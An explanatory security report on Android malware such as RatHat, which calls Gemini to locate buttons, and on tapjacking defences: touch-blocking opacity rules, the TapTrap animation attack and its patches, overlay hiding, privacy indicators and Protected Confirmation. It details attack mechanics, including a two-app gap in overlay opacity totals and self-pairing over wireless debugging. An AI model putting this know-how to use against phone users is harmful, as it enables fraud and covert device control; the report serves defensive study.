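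Like TZRat, RatHat pairs the phone with itself through wireless debugging. This gives it a command shell, which can run instructions with more power than an ordinary app has. The shell is outside Android's permission system (Cleafy, *From BlackCat to Panda Workshop*), so once RatHat has forged the answers needed for the pairing, it no longer depends on permission dialogs for much of what it does. Its background program keeps running until the phone restarts, even if the user deletes the app. A hidden program can also reinstall the app (Arntz, 2026, *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs*).

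Unlike most earlier trojans, RatHat can use an AI model to find where to tap. *New ‘RatHat’ Android Malware Leverages AI to Steal Financial Data* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the malware sends the model a text version of the current screen, taken from the accessibility tree, and requests the position of a particular control, the exact wording on the screen or an instruction to scroll. F6 identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model from 2025, so the task does not require the most capable AI available.

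Accounts differ on how much RatHat relies on the model. Arntz writes that it uses AI instead of a hardcoded script. Cleafy found that it uses fixed automation and turns to Gemini when that fails on an unfamiliar phone or in an unfamiliar language. Cleafy's account is more specific and comes from its own analysis of the malware, so the model is probably a backup for the script.

Even as a backup, it solves a problem for criminals. A fixed script looks for particular labels, controls or positions, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Android Malware Hijacks Google Gemini to Stay Hidden* explains that these vary between devices, Android versions and manufacturers' designs. PromptSpy had already used Gemini to keep itself pinned in the list of recent apps, because the gesture for doing this differs between phones. However, ESET had not detected PromptSpy on its customers' devices and thought it might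 be only a proof of concept.

The average technique in DVa's samples used 19.0 functions to inspect the screen and only 2.1 to act on it. These figures suggest that a language model is useful here because it can now work out what is on the screen, which took most of the programming.

Automated bank transfers may also become easier to program. To make a transfer without the user, malware has to navigate each bank's app, and developers have had to program this separately for every target. In the DVa study, samples could steal login details from 147 banking apps but make automatic transfers in only 35. Cleafy forecasts that AI models will reduce this work and recommends that banks prepare for more such fraud, but RatHat's known use of Gemini on the phone is for finding controls.

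The malware uses the model only to work out where to tap. It still needs the accessibility service to perform the tap, so the model gives it no new authority. ThaiCERT's *RedHook Android Malware Uses Wireless ADB to Control Infected Devices* describes another trojan that, once it has accessibility access, works through the settings screens and obtains the same kind of shell. Neither ThaiCERT nor Group-IB, which also analysed RedHook, attributes those steps to an AI model. Blocking accessibility services' taps on the pairing screen would stop both trojans there, whether or not a model chose the taps.

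Arntz warns that RatHat is harder for security tools to recognise by fixed rules because the path it takes varies. A rule based on a particular series of taps would become less reliable, but one that detects the outcome, such as an accessibility service turning on wireless debugging, would not depend on the route.

The number of people RatHat has affected is unclear. F6 found about ten infected devices in Russia and Belarus in October 2026. Cleafy counted nearly 100 separate installations of the operators' control panel since April, which suggests the developers rent the malware to other criminals. That count can't establish the number of victims, because each panel may have many or none.

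Using a commercial model also makes the operators dependent on its provider. Cleafy found RatHat's Gemini key in the malware's configuration, so Google could revoke it. Detecting the misuse from the requests alone would be harder, because a legitimate phone agent might also send requests to locate a button. If Google revoked the key, RatHat could still use its fixed script on phones where that script works.

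## Blocking touches that pass through another app's window

Malware without an accessibility service cannot press "Allow" itself, so it may use tapjacking to get the user to press it. If the malware's window hides the real button but lets touches pass through, the user's tap is an untrusted touch, meaning one that reaches an app after passing through a window of another app that Android does not trust.

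Android 12 and later versions block most untrusted touches by default. According to Google's *Behavior changes*, a guide for developers, the rule applies to every app, whichever Android version it targets. Malware therefore cannot avoid the rule by targeting an older version, and the app underneath gets the protection without any work by its developer.

### How Android decides whether to block a touch

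Once the input dispatcher has picked the window that should receive a touch, Android considers the windows in front of it that contain the same point, all of which have declined the touch. According to the documentation in the copy of Android's source code that e Foundation hosts, the decision depends on who owns those windows, what type they are and how opaque they are:

1. Android ignores windows that belong to the app receiving the touch.
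2. It ignores windows that it trusts, such as the keyboard, the voice assistant and the overlays of accessibility services.
3. It ignores windows that their app has hidden, and windows with an opacity of exactly zero.
4. If any remaining window is not an ordinary overlay, Android blocks the touch, however faint that window is.
5. If only ordinary overlays remain, Android works out the combined opacity of each app's overlays at that point. It blocks the touch if the total for any app is above 0.8, on a scale from 0 (fully transparent) to 1 (fully opaque).

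When Android blocks a touch, the app underneath doesn't receive it, and Android records in the system log the name of the app whose window was in the way. Few users read that log, so most notice only that the button did not respond.

The first exemption adds little risk, because an app that wanted to mislead people about its own buttons could label them falsely. The second is riskier, because malware that has obtained an accessibility service can draw trusted overlays.

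Fully transparent windows are exempt from this blocking. In *Exempt (0-opacity & NOT_TOUCHABLE) windows from occlusion detection*, Rufino, an Android engineer, explains that people would be confused if a window they could not see stopped their taps from working. Such a window also hides nothing, so it cannot mislead anyone about the button underneath. Rufino limited the exemption to an opacity of exactly zero, so even the smallest positive value the software can represent does not qualify.

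Google lets developers turn the rule off for one app or the whole phone during testing by sending a command through Android Debug Bridge. Malware that gains developer access to a phone, as TZRat does, could in principle do the same.

Android 12 also closed a way to cover the screen without the overlay permission. According to Android Developers, malicious apps could change the appearance of toast messages and show them while another app was open. Android 11 blocked this for apps built for that version, but attackers could sometimes get around the block until Android 12.

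### Why overlays may be up to 80% opaque

Ordinary overlays come from apps with the overlay permission. Many of these apps, such as night filters, need touches to pass through their windows, and the opacity limit allows this as long as some of the screen underneath shows through. If an app lacks the permission, Android blocks touches through its windows even when the windows are faint.

The limit does not ensure that the user can read what they are pressing. When an overlay has an opacity of 0.8, the colour of each point it covers is 80% overlay and 20% whatever is beneath. If a white overlay covers black text on a white background, the text appears at 0.8 × 255 + 0.2 × 0 = 204 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), which is pale grey on white. A user reading bold text on the overlay could easily miss it, though they would probably find it if they were looking for it.

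Android also uses the opacity set for the whole window, not that of the content drawn inside it. A large window, empty except for a small decoration, can therefore count as fully opaque. Android then blocks touches throughout the window, so a button beneath it can look uncovered but not work.

Google softened the rule because of problems with legitimate overlay apps. Rufino writes in *Cap alpha to max if SAW + FLAG_NOT_TOUCHABLE*, a note accompanying a change to Android's code ("alpha" means opacity), that Google had expected some overlay apps to break. It had seen this in test versions and contacted developers, some of whom fixed their apps. But the problem was more widespread than expected, and a phone manufacturer complained that it was severely affected.

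If an app asks for touches to pass through its overlay and sets the overlay's opacity above 0.8, Android now lowers the opacity to 0.8. The touch then reaches the app underneath unless another window blocks it. Harmless apps work again, though their overlays look slightly faded.

The change also means that Android no longer discards a tap that passes through a fully opaque malicious overlay. Instead, it makes the overlay one-fifth transparent and delivers the tap, so protection depends more on the user noticing the faint image underneath. This matters more for a payment or confirmation button in an app whose developer has added no protection than for a permission dialog, which Android keeps clear of other apps' overlays.

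### How Android combines several windows

An app could defeat a limit on single windows by stacking several faint ones. Android therefore calculates how opaque the stack is as a whole. A window with opacity *a* lets through a fraction 1 − *a* of what lies beneath it, and a second window lets through a fraction of what remains. For windows with opacities *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the combined opacity is:

1 − (1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂) × … × (1 − *a*ₙ)

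If an app shows two overlays with opacities of 0.5 and 0.7, each is below the limit, but together they let through only 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 of the image underneath. Their combined opacity is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, which is over the limit, so Android blocks the touch. The order of the windows doesn't matter, and an app can't get around the limit by splitting a dark cover into many faint layers.

| Other apps' windows in front of the touched point | Opacity that Android compares with 0.8 | What Android does |
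|---|---|---|
| One overlay at 0.8 | 0.8 | Delivers the touch |
| Two overlays from one app, at 0.4 and 0.6 | 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76 | Delivers the touch |
| Two overlays from one app, at 0.5 and 0.7 | 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85 | Blocks the touch |
| Two overlays from different apps, at 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.5 for one app and 0.7 for the other | Delivers the touch |
| An ordinary app screen at 0.3 | None, because only overlays have an allowance | Blocks the touch |

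The fourth row shows a gap in the rule. In the code that e Foundation hosts, Android calculates a separate total for each app and does not combine these totals. The user sees the same 85% cover whether it comes from one app or two, but Android blocks the touch only when one app produces all of it. An attacker would need two apps on the phone, both with the overlay permission, to exploit this. Google could close the gap by counting all apps together, but Android might then block touches that pass through both a night filter and a floating widget, even though each is harmless.

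### Checks that developers add to their own apps

Android had an older defence that developers could apply to individual buttons. *Obscure touch detection*, a guide by the security company Guardsquare, dates it to Android 2. When a touch passes through another app's window, Android attaches a flag to the touch before delivering it. If the developer has turned on filterTouchesWhenObscured, the button ignores flagged touches. Developers who want a different rule can write code to decide whether to accept each touch.

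FLAG_WINDOW_IS_OBSCURED means that another app's window covered the point the user touched. FLAG_WINDOW_IS_PARTIALLY_OBSCURED, added in Android 10, means that the point was clear but another window covered some other part of the app. The filterTouchesWhenObscured setting responds only to the first flag, so developers have to write their own check for the second.

Guardsquare now rates these checks as "usually redundant", which is fair for an app concerned only with opaque overlays on recent phones. But the filter is stricter than Android's default rule because it also rejects taps that pass through overlays with an opacity of 0.8 or less. It still helps on phones with Android 11 or earlier, which have no default block. In many cases, turning it on also restricts what untrusted accessibility services can do with the control. These are good reasons to keep the filter on a button that sends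 money.

Both the filter and the default block work only when the touch reaches the real button. If a malicious window accepts the touch, the app underneath receives no touch to check. The user has not pressed the hidden button, but may have typed a password into a fake form. Guardsquare lists opaque windows and fake app screens among the attacks that obscured-touch detection cannot stop.

### Why partial covering has no default protection

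According to Android Developers, Android does not protect by default against partial covering, in which an overlay hides something near a button but leaves the button visible. By default, Android checks only the windows in front of the touched point. If an overlay hides a payment amount but not the "Confirm" button, the tap passes through no other window, and Android delivers it as usual.

Fratantonio and colleagues exploited this kind of gap to hide the accessibility warning. Google has since protected important system screens by other means, but ordinary apps still need their own protection.

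If Android discarded every touch on a partly covered app, a chat bubble in one corner would disable the whole screen beneath it. Android also cannot tell which words a person needs to read before pressing a button. The app's developer knows this and can make the app reject taps on "Confirm" whenever anything covers part of the payment screen, while leaving the rest of the app usable. The developer can also have Android hide other apps' overlays while that screen is open.

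An attacker can partially cover a screen without an overlay. Android Developers describes an "activity sandwich", in which a malicious app opens another app's screen and covers part of it with its own. Hiding overlays does not prevent this, because the covering window is an ordinary app screen. The targeted app's developer can check for the partial-covering flag and prevent other apps from opening sensitive screens.

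### TapTrap hides the prompt itself

All of these defences check for a window in front of the button. *TapTrap* (Beer, Squarcina and colleagues, USENIX Security Symposium, 2025) showed that an app with no permissions on Android 15 could trick users into pressing a hidden button with nothing in front of it.

TapTrap exploits the animations that Android plays when one screen replaces another. An app can open another app's screen or a system prompt and choose how it appears, for example by fading or sliding in. The researchers used an animation that kept the new screen transparent, so the user still saw the original app while their taps went to the new screen in front of it.

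The hidden window is therefore the real permission dialog. Android's default rule checks the opacity of windows in front of the one that receives the touch, but here the transparent dialog itself receives the touch. Android does not set the obscured-touch flags because no other window covers the dialog. Removing overlays does not stop the attack either, because it does not use one.

*TapTrap!* (2025), an announcement from TU Wien Informatics, the university department where three of the four researchers work, describes a test of the attack on 20 people. The participants played a game in which they tapped small bugs to collect points. During the game, the app invisibly opened other screens. Some of the taps landed on those screens and gave the researchers permissions such as camera access.

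All 20 participants failed to notice at least one variant of the attack. The sample was as small as the one in the *Cloak and Dagger* test, but in both studies people trusted the screen to show what they were pressing.

Beer and colleagues found that the attack could go beyond a single permission and lead to a phone being erased without the user's approval. It could also target web pages. In the university's announcement, Beer said that it could in theory open a banking app.

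The researchers analysed the code of 99,705 apps from the Play Store and classed 76.3%, or about 76,000, as vulnerable because at least one of their screens met the conditions for the attack. This figure does not mean that the researchers carried out the attack against each app, or that every vulnerable screen contained a button an attacker would want pressed. It also does not measure the risk to permission dialogs, which belong to Android and were exposed regardless of which apps the user had installed.

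Beer and colleagues also searched the same apps for signs that criminals were already using TapTrap. According to their appendix on reproducing the results, the search found 61 different animations that ran longer than Android's intended limit, and 28 apps with animations that scored at least 50 on the researchers' scale of maliciousness. However, they found no evidence that any of the apps exploited the weakness.

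That is reassuring about the Play Store, but much of the malware that attacks system notices, including TZRat and the short-drama trojan in Taiwan, is distributed outside it, so a search of Play Store apps could not have found TapTrap in that malware.

TU Wien Informatics recommends watching for the icons that appear when an app uses the camera or microphone. TapTrap hides the permission dialog but not these icons, so an app that tricks the user into granting camera access should still trigger one when it opens the camera. But the icon appears too late to prevent the grant, and the app may wait until the user is not looking at the phone. The icons also don't help against an attack that erases the phone. The department also suggests turning off animations in the accessibility settings, which removes the feature the attack needs.

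### When Android fixed the weakness

By late July 2025, TapTrap had been fixed in Chrome, Firefox and GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, but not in Google's own Android. heise online's *GrapheneOS releases Android 16 in the stable channel* reported that month that a Google spokesperson had promised a later fix.

Google appears to have released the fix on 1 December 2025. Its *Android Security Bulletin* (2025) for that month lists CVE-2025-48621, which Google rated high severity and patched in Android 13 to 16. The flaw's entry in the public CVE catalogue, CVE Program's *CVE-2025-48621* (2025), describes it as an insecure default that makes tapjacking possible. The flaw was in the component that handles ordinary transitions between screens.

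OSV's *ASB-A-266433089* (2025), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, links the flaw to Google's patches for Android's transition component and input dispatcher. *When an opaque window has alpha < 0.5* (2025), by Google engineer Nan Wu, explains that the dispatcher no longer sends touches to a window that an app or the system has declared opaque if its current opacity is below one half. Wu reasons that such a window is probably fading out or undergoing some other visual change, which should not affect where touches go.

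The other patch, Wu's *Backport Cut max duration for default transition to 1500*, halves the maximum duration of a default transition. Wu considered the old limit "way too long, especially for tap jacking exploitation during animation".

TapTrap exploited these two conditions, a nearly invisible window that still received touches and an animation long enough for the user to tap that window. CVE-2025-48621 is therefore very probably the Android fix for TapTrap, although the name appears in neither the bulletin nor Wu's notes. Wu records an automated test for the dispatcher patch and a manual test for the shorter transition. Running the TapTrap demonstration app on a patched phone would test the fix more directly.

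CVE-2025-48621 seems to come from an earlier report. In *VsyncBreaker*, a talk for the Black Hat security conference, Cheng (2026) says the weakness was discovered in 2021 and reported in 2023. If so, Google had known about it for about two years when TapTrap became public. The CVEs that Beer and colleagues list for their own work concern browsers, including versions of Firefox before 136.

The same two patches also fix a second flaw. CVE Program's *CVE-2025-48639* (2025) describes a way for a user to unknowingly grant permissions to an app, again through the transition component. This description is even closer to the TapTrap demonstration, but since the same patches fix both flaws, there is no need to decide which identifier fits better.

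A phone has both patches if its security patch level is 1 December 2025 or later. Google later withdrew several other fixes from the bulletin because they were incomplete, but these two were still listed when it was last revised in March 2026. Phones that no longer receive updates do not get the patches, so their owners still have a reason to turn animations off.

The patches did not end tapjacking on Android. NVD's *CVE-2025-48597*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes another flaw in the December bulletin that could let an app trick someone into accepting a permission. Three months earlier, CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-22417* (2025) described a way around touch filtering, also in Android's code for transitions. Transitions are a recurring weak point because the windows shown on screen can briefly differ from the windows that receive touches.

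### What touch blocking leaves unprotected

Touch blocking takes effect only when the user taps. It stops Android from accepting a tap made through an overlay, but it does not uncover a hidden notice. Blocking works well for "Allow", because a discarded tap grants nothing. The protection is incomplete, since an overlay may still be 80% opaque or may hide the text beside the button.

Blocking these touches does almost nothing to protect indicators. A user learns that the microphone is on by seeing the dot, without tapping anything, so Android has no touch to block if another window covers the dot.

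Discarding a tap can produce the wrong result when the button is meant to stop something. If a window covers the button that ends an AI agent's task and Android rejects the user's tap, the agent keeps running. Similarly, malware stays installed if Android rejects a tap on the button that removes it. An overlay that accepts touches could block these buttons even without this rule, but they still need protection that keeps them visible and usable.

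Blocking these touches also does not stop an app from imitating the system. When an app draws a fake permission dialog or lock screen, the user touches the app's own window directly, without the touch passing through another window. Android therefore has no untrusted touch to detect, and the app can record whatever the user enters.

An accessibility service can also press a permission dialog's button without anyone touching the screen. Checking whether a touch passed through another app's window therefore cannot establish whether the user made the decision.

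## System screens and indicators that apps cannot cover

When Android discards a touch, the malicious window stays on the screen. Removing the window is a stronger defence because the user can then see the real screen and use its buttons. Briar's *API 31 tapjacking protection*, a note from the developers of a messaging app, describes a test of Briar with Red Moon, an app that tints the screen, on an Honor 70 Lite. Most of the phone's system UI stopped responding because it ignored touches that passed through Red Moon's window. Briar now has Android hide such windows while Briar's own screens are open, and keeps its old touch filter only as a backup.

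Android can prevent overlays from covering a window by placing the window above them in the stack, as it does with the status bar, or by hiding them while the window is open, as it does with permission dialogs.

### Layers reserved for the system

Android gives each type of window a layer number and draws windows with higher numbers in front. Proginn's *底层原理* (2022), a Chinese article for developers, reproduces the code that assigns the numbers:

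| Window | Layer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary app screen | 2 |
| Overlay from an app with the overlay permission | 12 |
| Keyboard | 15 |
| Status bar | 17 |
| Notification shade | 19 |
| Navigation bar | 24 |
| Overlay from an accessibility service | 31 |

The layer numbers vary between versions. One version that e Foundation hosts puts ordinary overlays on layer 11 and the status bar on layer 15, but the order is the same.

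An app cannot raise an ordinary overlay above the status bar by making it larger or more opaque, because the layer depends on the window's type. This protection is always on, so developers don't have to enable it for each icon. A permission dialog is on layer 2, so it needs a different defence.

### How Android hides overlays

A system screen can set a flag that makes Android hide other apps' overlays while the screen is visible. The flag hides apps' toasts and any window that needs the overlay permission, according to Ogunwale's *Added PRIVATE_FLAG_HIDE_NON_SYSTEM_OVERLAY_WINDOWS window flag*. When Ogunwale tested it on the list of recent apps, Facebook's floating chat bubbles disappeared when the list opened and returned when it closed.

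The flag predates Android 10, although Zhou and colleagues date it to that version. Weaver (2017), in *Back-port fixes for b/62196835*, added it to an earlier version of Android in July 2017, soon after the *Cloak and Dagger* attacks became public. Weaver tested it on the screen where users give an app accessibility access, which those attacks had covered.

Google extended the protection gradually. In *SoK: The Evolution of Trusted UI on Mobile*, Bove (2022) found that Android 7.1.2 to 10 hid overlays when users installed an app from a file, enabled an accessibility service or made an app a device administrator. These versions did not hide overlays when users switched on USB debugging, changed the screen lock or confirmed a factory reset. Bove also found that Android 11 protected the whole Settings app, but the Play Store's installation screen still had no protection.

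Hiding an overlay also takes a moment, because Android fades it out. Apps could once affect how long the overlay remained by choosing their own closing animation. Android now applies a short, standard animation to overlays that it forces off the screen, according to Android Open Source Project's *Use consistent animation when forcibly hiding non system overlay*. The project's *Do not allow custom animation of untrusted Toast* describes the same change for toasts.

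### The search for unprotected system screens

The flag works only on screens whose developers have set it. Zhou and colleagues point out that setting it everywhere would make overlays almost useless, because people spend much of their time in system apps such as the home screen and Settings. Developers therefore have to decide which screens need it.

Google's public guidance was little help in deciding which overlays count as security flaws. Google generally considers users to have approved an app's overlays when they grant it the overlay permission. Its *Bugs with negligible security impact* lists three exceptions. An overlay is a security flaw if it interferes with a permission decision, interferes with approval of an app installation, or hides a persistent sensor icon or similar privacy notice. Zhou and colleagues compared this list with ten overlay flaws that already had CVE numbers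 and found that only three matched it.

The researchers derived their own rule from 66 windows that Google had already protected. Four volunteers, all experienced with Android, spent five days studying the windows' code and behaviour. They concluded that a window needs protection if another app can open it directly, it performs a sensitive operation, and a single tap triggers that operation.

Their tool, OverlayChecker, applies this rule to the compiled code of system apps:

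1. It finds windows that an app can open directly, or through a background component that shows the user nothing.
2. It traces what each button does and looks for functions or data that Android guards with a permission.
3. It checks whether the operation needs other input first, such as typed text, and discards windows where it does.
4. It reports any remaining window that does not set the flag.

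The researchers then built test apps to check whether an overlay could deceive someone using the windows that the tool had reported.

In Google's own Android, protection improved with each version:

| Android version | Windows with the flag | Windows that needed it but lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 27 |
| 11 | 44 | 16 |
| 12 | 60 | 10 |
| 13 | 66 | 7 |

Google was still adding new unprotected windows during this period, two in Android 11 and one in Android 12.

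The researchers also tested Samsung's, Vivo's, Xiaomi's and Honor's versions of Android 12. In total they found 49 unprotected windows, ten in Google's Android 12 and 39 more in the manufacturers' versions. All four manufacturers had also inherited Google's ten. Seven of those ten remained in Android 13.

Users make important decisions in some of these windows. On Xiaomi and Honor phones, an overlay could cover the prompt that authorises debugging from a computer. On Samsung and Vivo phones, it could cover the prompt to unblock a camera or microphone that the user had switched off. In Google's version of Android, it could cover the warning that an app is harmful, which could lead the user to open the app anyway. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2021-39796* lists that last flaw as high severity and links it to Google's April 2022 security bulletin.

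By the time the study appeared, the companies had confirmed flaws in 15 of the 49 windows (three by Google, four by Samsung and eight by Vivo). Google had protected three of its ten windows by Android 13. Manufacturers could be slow to adopt Google's fixes. For example, Google had protected the prompt that turns on Wi-Fi, but Samsung's Android 12 still left it unprotected.

The true number of unprotected windows is probably higher. OverlayChecker missed three windows that Google later protected, because its rule did not cover sensitive operations on files such as bug reports. The rule also excludes windows that need several taps, because the researchers assumed that users would notice something wrong, but nobody did in the *Cloak and Dagger* test. More than 90% of the windows that Google had protected met the rule, but this is weak evidence for the rule because the researchers had derived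 it from many of the same windows.

The study ends with Android 13, so it cannot show how many screens lack the flag today. Even screens that set the flag depend on shared window-management code, where Google has continued to find flaws. OSV's *ASB-A-433251166* (2026) describes a flaw from the March 2026 bulletin that could let an overlay trick someone into accepting a permission. Intruder lists a flaw with the same effect in WindowState, which also contains the overlay-hiding code. In June, stack.watch's *Android WindowManagerService Class Local Privilege Escalation via Tapjacking* (2026) reported another in the function that adds windows to the screen.

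### Hiding overlays from ordinary apps

At first only system apps could hide overlays. Some researchers thought this ability was too powerful to give to other developers, but Bove argued that overlays were themselves too powerful and proposed a permission that would let an app hide them while it was active.

Android 12 introduced a similar feature, setHideOverlayWindows. A developer declares the HIDE_OVERLAY_WINDOWS permission and turns the feature on for a particular window. Android then keeps non-system overlays off that window, according to the code documentation that e Foundation hosts. This gives developers part of what Fratantonio and colleagues proposed in 2017.

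Hiding overlays protects against partial covering and fake login forms drawn over real ones, neither of which touch filtering prevents. Android versions before 12 lack this feature, so Guardsquare's *How to Detect and Prevent Android Overlay Attacks* (2023) suggests multi-factor authentication as a further defence against fake forms on phones running them.

Guardsquare's *Hide non-system overlays* notes that the feature does not stop a malicious app from opening its own ordinary screen in front of the real one. Guardsquare therefore recommends combining the feature with other defences and using it on every screen that asks for a PIN, password or card number.

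### What accessibility overlays can still cover

Android has a type of overlay that only accessibility services can create. In *APIs for an accessibility service to put interaction tracking overlays*, Svetoslav explains why it was needed. A service may have to place a window over the whole screen to catch the user's touches, then determine which control the user wants and operate it. An ordinary window would prevent the service from inspecting the content underneath, but this type does not.

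These overlays also help users directly. A service can draw a border around the item a screen reader is describing, or display buttons for adjusting the service, according to documentation hosted by e Foundation.

Android trusts accessibility windows because treating them like other overlays could lock disabled people out of their settings. Android Open Source Project's *Uses TYPE_ACCESSIBILITY_MAGNIFICATION_OVERLAY for window magnification* describes how Android's magnifier originally used an untrusted window type. When someone tapped a button through the magnifier, Android could mark the touch as obscured, which might leave the person unable to turn on an accessibility setting. Developers solved this by changing the magnifier's window type to a trusted one.

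The hiding code also appears to exempt accessibility overlays. The version that e Foundation hosts hides only toasts and the window types that need the overlay permission, and the accessibility overlay type is neither. The exemption depends on the type of window, not on the app that draws it. In Weaver's 2017 test, Android hid both an ordinary overlay and a toast displayed by an accessibility service.

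The code implies that malware with an accessibility service could draw over a permission dialog, even though the dialog sets the flag, and over the status bar, which is 14 layers below an accessibility overlay in the table above. Access Dots used an accessibility service to draw its own dots in the status bar, which shows that such a service can at least put something there.

Such an overlay could hide the real camera dot only if Android draws the dot in a window beneath the overlay. Android reserves the top layer for a system window that draws the display's rounded corners, according to code that e Foundation hosts. Drawing indicators on that layer would keep them visible above accessibility overlays without taking any function away from disabled people.

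The choice is harder for dialogs. If Android hid every accessibility overlay, a screen reader could not highlight "Allow" or "Don't allow" for someone with poor sight. Hiding only overlays from services that do not serve disabled people would require a reliable way to identify those services.

### What triggers each indicator

An indicator needs a window that apps cannot cover, but it also needs a trigger that they cannot avoid. The triggers differ:

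| Indicator | What triggers it | What does not trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | App ops records camera use by a non-system app, and the camera is switched on for the phone | Use by a system app |
| Microphone | App ops records microphone use by a non-system app, and the microphone is not muted | Use by a system app |
| Location, from Android 17 | App ops records location use by a non-system app running in the foreground | Use by an app in the background |
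| Screen sharing | An app records the screen through MediaProjection | Capture by a developer tool outside MediaProjection |

When a full-screen app hides the status bar, the camera and microphone icons move to the upper-right corner, according to Android Developers' *Explain access to more sensitive information*. An app therefore cannot remove them by going full-screen. The screen-sharing indicator also appears in the status bar.

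Google requires all manufacturers to include the camera and microphone indicators. An earlier version of the Android Open Source Project documentation states this requirement and sets rules for the indicators' visibility. The current version refers manufacturers to the Compatibility Definition Document, the rules a device must meet to count as compatible with Android. Google's bug rules also treat an overlay that hides a sensor icon as a security flaw.

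These rules protect the icon once Android shows it, but whether it appears depends on its trigger. The screen-sharing indicator turns on only when one particular recording interface is in use. TZRat streamed the screen through a developer tool instead, so the indicator stayed off although nothing covered it. The indicator worked as designed, but a user would take its absence to mean that nobody was recording the screen.

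Users may also infer more from other indicators than their triggers support. On Android 17, the location dot appears only for apps in the foreground, so someone who sees no dot may wrongly conclude that no app is using their location. The indicators exclude system apps because phones use their sensors for many built-in functions. A system app may therefore be using the camera even when the camera icon is dark.

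The list behind the indicators has a smaller gap. According to the Android Open Source Project, it shows every app that is using the camera or microphone, but only one of the apps that stopped using them in the previous 15 seconds. For location, Android 17 lists all the recent apps.

Showing the screen-sharing indicator for every recording of the display would block the method TZRat uses. It would also produce more notices, some for harmless system functions, and users might start to ignore them. Google could limit the number of notices by exempting only named system components.

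System UI also checks a configuration switch before it shows the camera and microphone icons, because Google ships the feature to phones before enabling it. Any program that could change this switch could turn the icons off without drawing a window over them, so Android has to protect the switch as carefully as the screen.

### Confirmation on protected hardware

All the defences so far assume that Android itself is working properly. If an attacker controls the kernel, the core of the operating system, they can draw anything, record anything and fake touches. Android Protected Confirmation is designed to work even then. It shows a short message and collects the user's answer through the trusted execution environment, a protected part of the phone's hardware that runs separately from Android.

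Google introduced the feature with Android 9 for decisions such as payments. The Android Developers Blog (2018) also describes work with the US Food and Drug Administration on using phones to control medical devices such as insulin pumps. With a pump, the process set out in Android Developers' *ConfirmationPrompt* would work as follows:

1. During set-up, the pump's app creates a pair of cryptographic keys on the phone. The phone will use the private key to sign a message only if the user has confirmed that message on the protected screen.
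2. The app sends the public key to the pump, with certificates proving that the private key has this restriction. The pump checks the certificates and stores the key.
3. When the user requests a dose, the pump sends the phone a random number that it will accept only once.
4. The protected screen displays the dose, and the user confirms it.
5. The app signs the confirmed text and the random number, and sends them to the pump with the signature.
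6. The pump checks the signature, the text and the number before delivering the dose.

The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old approval. Checking the text is just as important, because the text is the only part the user has approved. If malware asked the user to confirm a dose of 2 units and then requested 20, the pump would detect that the approved text did not match the request.

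The Android Open Source Project's *Protected confirmation implementation* requires manufacturers to ensure that Android's kernel cannot alter the message or fake a button press while the message is on the screen. If the phone uses a physical button, no component that the kernel controls may be able to send a signal along the button's wire. No notification may cover the message, and the phone must cancel the request if the whole text does not fit on the screen. The buttons must stay inactive for at least one second so that someone who was already tapping does not confirm by accident. Screen-sharing software may not show or confirm the message, so a remote operator cannot see or approve it.

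Protected Confirmation therefore provides all three properties of a trustworthy notice, at least for the device or server that receives the signature. The user can see the whole message, the message comes from protected hardware, and the user answers with a physical action. A malicious app can still draw a copy of the screen that the user may be unable to tell from the real one, but responding to the copy produces no valid signature.

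The signature shows that someone holding the phone confirmed the text, but not who they were or whether they understood it. Android Developers' *Android Protected Confirmation* warns that the message is not necessarily secret. The feature protects only transactions for which an app requests it and the recipient checks the signature. It does not cover Android's permission dialogs, which remain ordinary screens.

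Another problem is that Android may refuse to display a protected message while an accessibility service is running. Malware with such a service could not forge an approval, but it might prevent the user from giving a real one. A blind person who relies on a screen reader could lose access to the feature. If a payment app accepted an ordinary confirmation instead, malware could force it to use the weaker method by keeping its accessibility service running.

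### Whether phones still offer Protected Confirmation

Protected Confirmation has always been optional for manufacturers. The Pixel 3 and Pixel 3 XL were the first phones to support it, and Bove also lists the Pixel 4 among the early devices.

Google later began to retire Android Protected Confirmation. OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a code change hosted by an independent version of Android, gives the reasons. Each manufacturer had to write and maintain its own display software for the protected hardware, which was expensive, and few app developers used the feature. The change recommended instead using keys that the phone unlocks only after the user authenticates, for example with a fingerprint. It acknowledged that these are less secure. They can show that the owner was present, but not which text the owner saw.

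Developers then reversed the change. OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"* gives the reason as "fix inadvertent partial deprecation", which doesn't make clear whether Google had dropped the plan or had only carried it out incorrectly. In February 2026, Android Developers' reference page still listed the feature without a deprecation notice.

An app can therefore still request a protected confirmation, but many phones may be unable to provide one. The withdrawn notice mentioned "the lack of devices supporting the feature". Developers have to check each phone for support and decide what to do without it. For a bank or the maker of an insulin pump, the safest choice is to require approval on a separate device, because an ordinary Android dialog cannot offer the same guarantee.

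## Limits on which apps may use accessibility services

Blocking touches and hiding overlays do little against an accessibility service, which can press buttons without the user touching the screen and draw windows that Android treats as trusted. Google has therefore tried to limit which apps get accessibility access and what they can do with it. Its rules apply three tests, each of which can fail independently.

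| Test | Question | Android feature | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Where did the app come from? | Restricted settings, since Android 13 | Malware arrives by a route that Android accepts, or the user lifts the block |
| Purpose | Does the app exist to help people with disabilities? | The isAccessibilityTool declaration, which Advanced Protection enforces in Android 17 | Malware makes a false declaration, or a useful app has a purpose that Google does not accept |
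| Data | Which parts of another app may the service read or press? | accessibilityDataSensitive | The other app's developer has not marked the sensitive parts |

A password manager from the Play Store passes the test of where an app came from but fails the test of whether it is meant for accessibility. A screen reader downloaded from its developer's website fails the first test and passes the second.

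### Restricted settings

On Android 13 and later, a feature called restricted settings blocks users from turning on the accessibility service of a sideloaded app, which is one installed from a file or website instead of an app store. Bayton's *Android 13 & up restricts permissions when apps are sideloaded* gives the original message, "For your security, this setting is currently unavailable." Newer versions warn that the permission could put the user's personal and financial data at risk.

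Android 13 applied the same block to notification access, which lets an app read the notifications of every other app. Kaspersky's *Restricted Settings in Android 13 and 14* explains that malware can use this access to collect one-time banking codes and take over accounts.

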